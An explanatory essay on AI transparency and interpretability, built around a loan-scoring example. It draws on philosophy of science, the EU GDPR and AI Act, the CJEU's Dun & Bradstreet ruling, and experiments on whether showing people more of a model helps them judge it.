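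Greif reports Boge's distinction between not seeing how a model operates and not seeing what it represents. The second problem may remain even when a model is clear to everyone. Applicants can see exactly how the points rule operates, but they can't tell from it whether missed payments are a good sign of future default, or whether each year of steady income is worth two points.

### What an outsider can do with each version of the loan score

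A judge can also have some of the three abilities it needs without the others. In the table, the outsider has suitable hardware and gets only what the lender publishes, except where the last column mentions test applications.

| Version | Understand it? | Predict its decisions? | Question it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published points rule | Yes | Yes, by doing the sum | Yes, by working out invented cases |
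| Published network | No | Yes, by running it | Yes, by running it on invented cases |
| Withheld points rule | No | Only by guessing from past decisions | Only if the lender answers test applications |
| Withheld network | No | Only by guessing from past decisions | Only if the lender answers test applications |

Disclosure and comprehensibility can each occur without the other. Publishing the network gives the outsider only two of the three abilities, while the lender's staff understand the rule that is withheld from outsiders. Creel's examples show that every "yes" under prediction holds only if the lender publishes the system it actually runs and runs it on accurate data.

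A complete description of something can fail to help people understand it. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large as the empire it depicts, and later generations find it useless. A helpful account of a model has to contain less than the model does. Demichelis infers that total transparency is unattainable for neural networks and that people will have to make do with partial interpretations. This is a version of the fallback view in which the fallback is permanent. The argument doesn't apply to the points rule, which is already small enough to understand as it is.

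The two withheld versions look identical until the lender agrees to answer test applications, and such testing can completely replace disclosure only for very small systems. If the rule uses whole years of steady income from 0 to 40 and missed payments from 0 to 20, there are 41 × 21 = 861 possible applications. A tester could submit them all and learn every decision the rule could make, and probably the rule itself. If the network uses twenty inputs with ten possible values each, there are 10²⁰ possible applications, and submitting them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

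Understanding a rule doesn't let someone predict everything about its effects, either. Someone who knows the points rule can predict any applicant's score, but can't tell from the rule what share of applicants the lender will refuse in a fishing town where most work is seasonal. That requires data about the people who live there. Kroll objects to an individual right to explanation partly because it sidesteps such effects on groups. An auditor who understands nothing about the published network but runs it on realistic applications from the town can estimate the refusal rate better than someone who has read the points rule but has no applications to try.

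### What running the network cannot show

An auditor who runs the published network learns what it does with the applications tried. Suppose it wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000, and the auditor can recognise a wrongful refusal on sight. If the auditor tries 1,000 applications chosen at random, the chance of encountering no wrongful refusal is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

So nine in ten such audits would find nothing wrong, although the network would wrongly refuse about 100 people in every million. The auditor would need about 30,000 applications to reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5 percent, and ten times as many if the fault were ten times rarer.

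Choosing test cases deliberately helps only if the auditor guesses which ones matter. Suppose the network penalises certain addresses, but only for applicants who have moved within the past year. The auditor takes an application from someone who has lived in the same place for ten years, changes the address and gets the same score. The result is correct, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the network ignores addresses.

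Similarly, Creel argues that tracing the path from one input to one output doesn't make the whole model transparent. Otherwise a model might count as transparent because someone could trace the single case in which it immediately produced an error message. In her view, predicting a system's behaviour requires knowing how its parts work together, because there is no limit to the number of possible inputs. Someone who reads the points rule has that knowledge. The rule doesn't include the address, so the reader can rule out its influence for every possible applicant, including those nobody has thought to test.

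### Whether a judge needs either one

The philosopher Maya Krishnan challenges the idea that interpretability and similar qualities should be requirements for AI at all. Pedeferri (2021) summarises her as arguing that the terms are neither clear nor easy to put into technical practice, and that people mostly want these qualities as means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy. *EIS II*, an online essay about interpretability research, quotes her remark that solving the underlying problems "need not involve something that looks like an 'interpretation'". The essay keeps the word but broadens it to cover any useful insight into a model, including the inference that a model trained on a biased dataset is probably biased too.

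Krishnan's argument works well for goals that people can measure from outside. If the goal is for a mortgage lender to treat equally qualified applicants equally, an auditor can submit matched applications and the lender can adjust the network until the difference disappears, without either of them defining interpretability. But an applicant who wants to know why she was refused is asking how the network reached its decision, which she can't learn from a measurement of fairness. The vagueness of the general terms also doesn't make every narrower term vague. Simulatability is precise enough to test when the reader and time limit are specified.

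Reliabilists hold that people may rely on a system because its outputs have proved dependable. Creel reports that Humphreys recommended something close to this in 2004. He thought scientists should stop insisting on transparency where nobody can remove the opacity, and improve their models by trial and error. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) also argues that trust in AI-based science doesn't require full transparency. He agrees that scientists have to be able to trust one another, but thinks they can take appropriate responsibility for opaque systems, and he stresses the similarities between the opacity of AI and that of people.

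Some reliabilists require more than a good record of past outputs. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) counts a system as reliable if it has a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. He looks for three types of evidence: technical evidence, such as good handling of data and errors; sound use of scientific knowledge; and results that have survived debate among experts. His example of a system that lacked such evidence is Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. An assessor could have recognised all of these as warning signs without following the program's calculations.

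Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and the network classified about 95 percent correctly. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence that the original result was not an artefact of the training. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network used only facial features.

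Durán also thinks that transparency would not have helped, because Wu and Zhang would have been defending the network's output by citing the same functions that produced it. This argument is incomplete, because if an explanation tool showed that the network relied on features with no scientific connection to crime, that would be a reason to reject the network's output. Durán concedes that a supporter of such tools could make a similar argument.

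Durán's proposal looks less opposed to transparency when his terms are compared with Mittelstadt's. Durán rejects basing a verdict on knowledge of the algorithm's inner workings, which Mittelstadt calls interpretability. He would base it instead on evidence about how people built, tested and debated the system, much of which Mittelstadt would call transparency. An outside judge can weigh that evidence only if someone discloses it.

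The makers' credentials are not an adequate substitute for evidence about the system itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a view on which people can trust computer simulations because they can trust the experts and methods behind them. Symons and Alvarado object that this trust does not automatically extend to the simulation. People don't trust someone to do mathematics well merely because they trust mathematics; they want evidence of that person's ability. By the same reasoning, a lender would have to show how its network performs, even if distinguished experts trained it.

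### Hidden faults and changed conditions

Creel agrees that a system's record matters but thinks it is a poor way to find hidden faults. Scientists can often check a result only by further computation, so a wrong answer may look like any other. Similarly, lenders learn whether the people they approved repay their loans, but not whether the people they refused would have. A wrongful refusal therefore never appears as an error in the lender's record, and the record is least informative about the applicants most likely to contest a decision.

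One of Creel's examples is a network that Google researchers trained to recognise objects in photographs. They generated images showing what it had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, and many included a forearm or biceps. The network had apparently learned from photographs in which someone was holding the weights. Creel thinks the researchers would probably not have discovered this from its successful classifications alone. The coding errors in CLASS and CAMB only partly support her position. They had survived in popular software, which counts against relying on reputation, but comparing outputs revealed them, and reliabilists can do that too. Access to the code matters more for finding the cause of a discrepancy and correcting it.

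A record also becomes less informative when conditions change. Demichelis notes that a model can do very well on standardised tests and then fail on unfamiliar cases outside the laboratory. He mentions an image classifier that treats snow as a sign of a wolf because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Its record would be excellent as long as new photographs were similar. Someone who knew that it relied on snow could predict, before it made any mistakes, that it would fail to recognise wolves photographed in summer.

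Durán counts tolerance of new conditions as technical evidence, so he could ask for tests on summer photographs. Such evidence is sometimes enough without knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose the loan network makes the right decision for 98 percent of employees and 68 percent of self-employed applicants. If nine applicants in ten are employees, it is right in 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 percent of cases. If the lender then expands until half of its applicants are self-employed, the figure falls to 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 68 = 83 percent, although the network hasn't changed. An auditor couldn't have foreseen this from the original 95 percent alone, but could have done so from the results for each group, without understanding the network's weights. The lender would first have had to disclose those results.

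## What laws, standards and a European court accept as enough

A lender that knows its network is right for 98 percent of employees but only 68 percent of self-employed applicants has little reason to publish the second figure unless someone can require it to. Laws and court rulings determine who can demand such information and how much is enough, while voluntary standards influence what companies disclose without being asked. These sources are good evidence of what institutions mean by disputed terms such as "transparency", but they don't show that anyone understands a given system, because a legislature can require an intelligible explanation without testing whether readers understand one.

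### Three ways of relating the words

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The guidelines make transparency one of seven requirements and divide it into traceability, explainability and communication. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For those cases it suggested other measures, such as keeping records, allowing audits and being open about what the system can do.

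Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act treats transparency as a means to interpretation. It requires providers, who develop "high-risk" systems, to make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and deployers are the organisations that use them. A deployer can interpret a system's output without understanding the model. For example, a bank that bought the loan network could interpret a score of 5 if it knew that the approval line was 4, how often the network was right and for which applicants.

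The rest of the article mostly lists what providers must disclose. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must give results for particular groups only "when appropriate", and information to help deployers interpret the output only "where applicable". A provider could argue over when each qualification applies, but it would struggle to defend leaving out a 30-point gap between employees and the self-employed. The page includes amendments up to 27 July 2026 and marks none in this article. Its summary, which has no legal force, says deployers must be able to "understand" outputs, which is arguably a stricter standard than interpreting them.

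In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls transparency, explainability and interpretability "distinct characteristics that support each other" in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary risk framework. It defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation, and interpretability to the meaning of its output in light of its purpose. NIST links transparency to what happened, explainability to how the system made a decision, and interpretability to why. For the applicant with four years of steady income and two missed payments, the three answers might be that she scored 2 and needed 4, that the sum was 8 − 6, and that the lender takes missed payments as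 a sign that she may not repay.

The three qualities are less separate than the definitions suggest. NIST also writes that transparency promotes higher levels of understanding, which is true only if people can make sense of the information they receive. Its definitions have also changed before. NIST's *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) treated all three qualities as matters of how people perceive a system, and transparency meant that the output was sufficient to evaluate compliance. NIST is now revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The White House instructions listed on the framework's page concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. They don't cover these definitions, but a new edition could still change them.

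NIST and the AI Act both apply interpretability to a system's output, whereas Mittelstadt and Hohensinner and colleagues apply it to the model. This difference matters to anyone who buys or assesses a system, because a vendor could meet an official demand for interpretability with a product that these researchers would call uninterpretable.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave a much more detailed account of what is enough in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

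CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed in some cases, for instance when they are necessary for a contract, but the person then has the right to human review and to contest the result. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

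Here one company produced the score and another refused the contract, but that didn't defeat the claim. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the CJEU had ruled in a 2023 case about SCHUFA that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

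The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the information. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected everything it hadn't already told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weighting. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, and the city refused, although the company had told her nothing more.

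CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noticed that the information the company had given her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment the operator acted on had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed four things the company should disclose: the data about CK that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, a numerate person could have redone the calculation and seen whether the company's account was true. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

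### Why a formula was not enough

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose official translations differ in sense. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest usefulness, the Romanian one relevance, and the Spanish and Polish ones importance, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The judges treated these senses as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the information, reasoning that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it. They concluded that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case.

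To meet this duty, a company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. Handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. A company that chooses a model nobody can follow has to give the same explanation as one that uses simple arithmetic.

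The CJEU wrote that the Vienna court might, for example, find it enough for Dun & Bradstreet to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. If the Vienna court confirms that the result the operator used differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, but the ruling gives CK little help in checking whether the company has complied. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. Another part of the same article lets CK check that her personal data are correct, but that doesn't show whether the company weighed them as it claims. She also had to wait until February 2025 for the ruling, more than five years after the Federal Administrative Court had decided in her favour.

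The GDPR can be read two ways on whether intelligibility is part of transparency. One of its introductory recitals makes ease of understanding part of "the principle of transparency", while Article 12 lists "transparent" and "intelligible" side by side, as if they were different qualities. The judges didn't have to choose between these readings, because a company must provide both qualities either way.

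### The ruling applied to the two published lenders

The judges objected to formulas that are not concise and intelligible, but the published points rule is a simple formula. If the lender sends the applicant who scored 2 the rule and the two figures it holds about her, she can see which information the lender used, how it used that information and what would have changed the result. If she has in fact missed only one payment, she will know that correcting the record would reverse the refusal.

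Changing one figure is not always enough. An applicant with one year of steady income and three missed payments scores 2 − 9 = −7. Five years of income would raise her score only to 10 − 9 = 1, and a clean payment record would raise it only to 2. To be approved, she would need at least two years of income with no missed payments, four years with one, or five years with two. Those three combinations cover every approval, so for this rule she can learn as much about who gets a loan from a short list of counterfactuals as from the formula.

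Publishing ten million weights would fail the CJEU's test because they are neither concise nor intelligible. The lender can still produce counterfactuals by rerunning the network on altered applications. If the network uses twenty inputs with ten possible values each, there are 20 × 9 = 180 ways to change one input and 190 × 81 = 15,390 ways to change two, and a computer can quickly try them all. As long as the lender has kept the version that made the decision, each result accurately shows what the network would have done.

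The explanation has to be concise, however, so the lender must choose which results to report. Suppose the lender would have approved the application if the applicant had either missed one fewer payment or lived two streets away. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would be accurate, but it would hide the role of her address, which is more objectionable. She is entitled to understand which of her data the lender used, so the address should at least appear among the inputs, but she couldn't tell from a list of twenty inputs which ones were decisive.

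Three or four counterfactuals also don't describe the principles the network applied, whereas the three combinations do describe the points rule. A national court could reasonably ask for more, since the CJEU said only that such a court could find counterfactuals sufficient.

### When the company claims a trade secret

A lender that has published its model can't claim the model as a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender that withholds its model could meet all three conditions. Austrian law went further by generally denying people access to their data when access would compromise a company's business or trade secret.

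The CJEU ruled that a state cannot fix the outcome in advance like this. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case. It may let the applicant see all or part of the information, but she should not be left with none at all.

Under this arrangement, officials can receive the formula while the applicant receives an account she can understand. The GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy, which partly addresses the company's concern. An expert at the authority could also check whether the account is faithful to the formula, as the Vienna court had proposed. But the CJEU mentioned only the weighing of interests in its answer, so an applicant cannot count on anyone making this check.

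### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

A lender can avoid making solely automated decisions by having a loan officer consider the network's score and then decide. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation in such cases. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the terms of this right, which differ from those of the GDPR right in several ways.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
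|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Those that rest solely on automated processing | Those that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output |
| With what effects? | Legal or similarly significant | The same, if the person also considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who explains? | The company that controls the data processing | The deployer |
| What must it explain? | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

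Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The annex includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. The published points rule probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. An applicant rejected under that rule could still rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that this condition and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit the article's practical effect. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU reached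 a similar conclusion about the GDPR because that law includes a right to contest. Article 86 includes no such right, but a recital of the AI Act supports BEUC's position by describing the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights.

The wording gives deployers considerable discretion. A loan officer could write to an applicant that the network's score weighed heavily and that the main element was the two missed payments, without describing how the network works. If the officer took that reason from an explanation tool, the letter would be only as faithful as the tool. If the officer always followed the score, the applicant could argue that the decision was really automated and demand the fuller explanation the GDPR requires.

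### Which duties apply now

The high-risk rules were due to apply to lenders and other users of Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, including Article 13, so providers do not yet have to meet that article's requirements.

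Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't mention. The article therefore applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date on the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A refused applicant could try to use the right today, but a lender would have two replies.

The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so the lender could argue that its network doesn't yet legally count as high-risk. It could also point to Article 111, under which the Act covers most high-risk systems that are on the market before the new date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a private lender that installed a network in 2026 avoid Article 86 for as long as it left the design alone. Whether monthly retraining changes a design significantly is unclear. Public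 authorities have less freedom, because the providers and deployers of systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs don't change.

Official guidance may settle some of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026 and must issue final ones by August 2027. Until then, someone who wants an explanation of an automated credit decision has a firmer claim under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

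### Owed in its own right

Whether these texts support the fallback view depends on what transparency means. If transparency means disclosure, the CJEU has rejected the view. The lender that published ten million weights withheld nothing about its model, but it still owes the applicant an explanation.

The ruling fits the fallback view reasonably well if transparency means what Rosenfeld and Richardson mean by it, a model that users can understand and that serves as its own interpretation. The lender with the points rule can rely mostly on the rule to explain its decisions, and the judgment doesn't require it to add a tool. The lender with the network has to produce something extra because users can't understand its decisions from the model alone.

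However, none of these texts requires a lender to choose a model that people can understand, as the first lender did, when one is available. Article 13 comes closest because it requires providers to design systems to be transparent, but only enough for deployers to interpret the output. An auditor who wants to check a model's weights for a fault that nobody has thought to test for, like the one in the pneumonia model, could not use these texts to insist on a model whose weights people can interpret. Because the CJEU allows that counterfactuals may be sufficient, an applicant can receive a lawful explanation of a decision made by a network that nobody understands.

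## Experiments on whether people judge better when shown more

To test whether people judge an AI system better when they see more of it, researchers usually show everyone the same model making the same decisions and vary what else each group sees. They measure whether people can predict the model's decisions, catch its errors or notice that it is unfair. Extra information has helped with some of these tasks and made others harder.

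### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in the United States, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the formula behind the prediction. The formula used either all eight facts or only two:

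price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the two-fact formula gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. It is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since applying it takes hardly more work than applying the loan rule.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see the two-fact formula guessed much more accurately than everyone else. The paper doesn't report an effect size, but its test statistics correspond to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. These are large effects, since a standard deviation measures how far individuals typically are from the average.

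Seeing the formula did not help people catch the model's mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula gives a price of $1,516,000. That is probably far too high, because the second and third bathrooms add $700,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people who estimated without a model valued it lower. People who saw the formula corrected the model's price by less than people who saw only the prediction.

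| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the inflated price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the national median | Yes, by about 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote down their own estimates before hearing of the model | No significant difference |
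| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Without the warning, yes, by about 0.36; with it, no significant difference |

These effects, again calculated from the test statistics, are much smaller than the gain in prediction, and they depend on how unusual the case is. The two-fact formula overestimated the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms by $541,000, yet how far people departed from its prediction did not differ significantly between the clear and hidden displays in any of the three experiments that included this apartment.

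Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload is the cause, because the numbers in the formula take up attention and people overlook the apartment's strange layout. A second possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the formula had just guessed the model's inflated price accurately, which may have pulled their own estimates up. The harm remained in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.

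The warning in the fourth experiment pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It removed the difference between the displays for one of the two odd apartments and reduced it from about 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations for the other. This fits the overload explanation, although a red message asking people to take the layout into account would probably help whatever the cause.

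Misunderstanding the model also happened to improve the estimates of people who could not see the formula. They apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, guessed a low prediction and then kept their own estimates low.

Seeing the formula didn't make people rely on the model more when it was right, either. On ordinary apartments, participants followed a two-fact model with a visible formula no more closely than an eight-fact model with a hidden one. On average, they would have estimated prices better by accepting the model's predictions unchanged. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the whole eight-fact formula did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices, though the researchers only looked for this pattern after seeing the data.

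The same difficulty could affect a loan officer who sees the points rule on every application. She might confirm that 10 − 9 = 1 but not notice that an applicant with three missed payments has had an account for only one month. Seeing the rule would have helped her predict the score but not spot the error in the file.

Yet the researchers themselves used the formula to find the model's weakness. They saw that it put a high value on each extra bathroom, so they looked for apartments with too many of them. They say this would have been harder with a hidden model. Working out where a model is likely to fail is much closer to an auditor's job than pricing apartments one at a time.

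### Accurate facts about a discriminatory model

In the apartment experiments, people saw the model's mechanism. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) kept the mechanism hidden and added other information. The model supposedly predicted who would pass the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

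The model was right about 93.7 percent of candidates. A model that passed everyone would have been right about 94.8 percent, because most candidates in the data passed, but participants never saw that figure.

All 83 participants reviewed eight candidates. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the model's decision and some information about who had built the model. Another group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The last group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's and short profiles of three similar candidates. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results. If they had shown the model's predictions instead, participants might have noticed that it predicted failure for Black men who had passed.

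People who saw the most agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other groups. They also wrongly followed it more often, in 89.3 percent of errors compared with 75.3 percent. They reported more trust in the model than the group that saw the least, and more satisfaction with the explanation than either of the other groups.

The evidence that participants shown more thought the model fairer is weaker. Participants rated racial fairness, gender bias, bias in general and ethics, and only the racial fairness ratings differed significantly between groups. On a seven-point scale, these averaged 3.9 in the group with the least information and 4.8 in both of the others. The p-value was 0.035, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3.5 percent of the time if the displays had no effect. This is above 0.0125, the stricter threshold often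 used for four tests (0.05 ÷ 4). With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed real differences in the other ratings.

The written answers are consistent with the race rating. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody worked out the rule, and only three people came somewhat close.

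All the added facts were accurate, but none revealed how the model decided or whom it failed. The study therefore tests the effect of disclosing more information, not of disclosing the mechanism. The whole rule fits in one short sentence, and someone who read it would probably not have rated the model as fair. A table of predictions by race and sex would also have exposed the rule. The results are a warning about vendors who choose what to disclose. A lender could answer a request for transparency with a long, truthful document that omits the one fact an applicant needs, and the document's length might itself make the lender more persuasive.

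### Showing people the bias itself

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried disclosing information about unfairness directly. They asked 48 laypeople in the United States (12 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women) to decide whether to grant parole. The researchers copied real criminal records and varied the person's race and sex, so that every group of candidates had the same mix of histories and the same rate of reoffending.

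Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart supposedly showed how biased the AI was, against whom, and which features contributed, but the researchers had generated its numbers at random rather than from a real model. They also made half of the recommendations right and half wrong.

Participants were about 60 percent accurate in all three conditions, but the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was much smaller with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations made people fairer. Seven of their ten measures of bias differed significantly between the conditions.

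The result could also come from the different numbers of decisions. Participants made 8 alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. An unprejudiced person judging four Black and four white candidates could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. With more decisions, these chance differences partly even out. The last row of the table gives the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time.

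| | Alone | With AI recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect of the unequal numbers in a simulation they ran beforehand. But chance alone would produce most of the improvement in this table. Repeating the study with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the unequal numbers explain the improvement.

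The share of parole denials that were correct also rose, from 45 percent when people decided alone to 53 percent with recommendations and 63 percent with the chart. The 45 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy. Half the candidates reoffended, so anyone who was right about more than half of the candidates must have been right in more than half of their denials. People who denied nobody parole may have counted as zero, which would happen most often with only eight decisions.

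The chart didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and they found the system harder to use with the chart. Its sole purpose was to show the amount and direction of bias, but people identified the amount correctly only 65 percent of the time and the direction only 60 percent of the time.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave people a more realistic auditing task. They built a dashboard, FairAware, for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers, and tested it on 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers. The data were artificial, and the researchers had added biases to them based on interviews. The dashboard scored how the system treated each group on four measures of fairness. One measure was the rate at which a group got suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group.

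Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen, such as age or gender. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. As a group, they did far better than Correll and colleagues' participants, none of whom identified the rule. The tasks are not equivalent, but the main difference is probably that FairAware showed each group's results, so participants didn't have to infer them from individual cases.

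Participants could find the disadvantaged group without understanding the dashboard's measures. Their median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was 39.6 percent before they used it and 43.2 percent afterwards, and neither score predicted who would succeed. Those who succeeded had spent longer on the task, though that doesn't prove extra time would have helped the others.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of it correlated only 0.26 with their test scores, but 0.51 with how familiar they already were with fairness measures. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. People who already knew the terms tended to feel that they understood the tool, whether or not they did. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension checks into such tools, because asking reviewers whether they understand reveals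 little.

### Clinicians and other experts

The HR employees did no better than the job seekers at finding bias or understanding the dashboard. Studies of other experts give mixed results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that, in a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, advice from a biased AI system that came with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. Because that figure combines the effects of the bias and the explanations, it shows that the explanations failed to prevent the harm, but not that they made it worse.

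People can also make the opposite mistake of disregarding good advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which this was the more common and more serious failure. A display that only makes people agree more would help in those settings but do harm where the advice is biased. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement separately for right and wrong advice to judge whether an explanation works.

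In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used a "concept bottleneck" model, a neural network that first estimates features with names people recognise and then bases its answer on those estimates. For a photograph of a skin condition, the features included "plaque" and "scale". Besides looking at the estimates, participants could move a slider to change a feature and see whether the diagnosis changed. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images, and 104 laypeople played the card game blackjack with advice from a similar model.

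Seeing the features made people agree with the model more but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Participants who changed the features often came to trust the model more, sometimes wrongly. Furby and colleagues also found that people had to interact with the model several times to understand how it decided, but only 7 of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 laypeople who had sliders used them.

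The way AI support is presented can affect experts' judgments in ways that accuracy scores do not reveal. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran an online experiment with 290 people to compare AI support that recommended an answer with support organised around hypotheses. Participants performed equally well with both, but the recommendations led them to require less evidence before deciding, which changed the kinds of errors they made. This was as true of experts as of novices. For a lender, such a shift could mean fewer bad loans but more wrongful refusals, which harm applicants, at the same overall accuracy.

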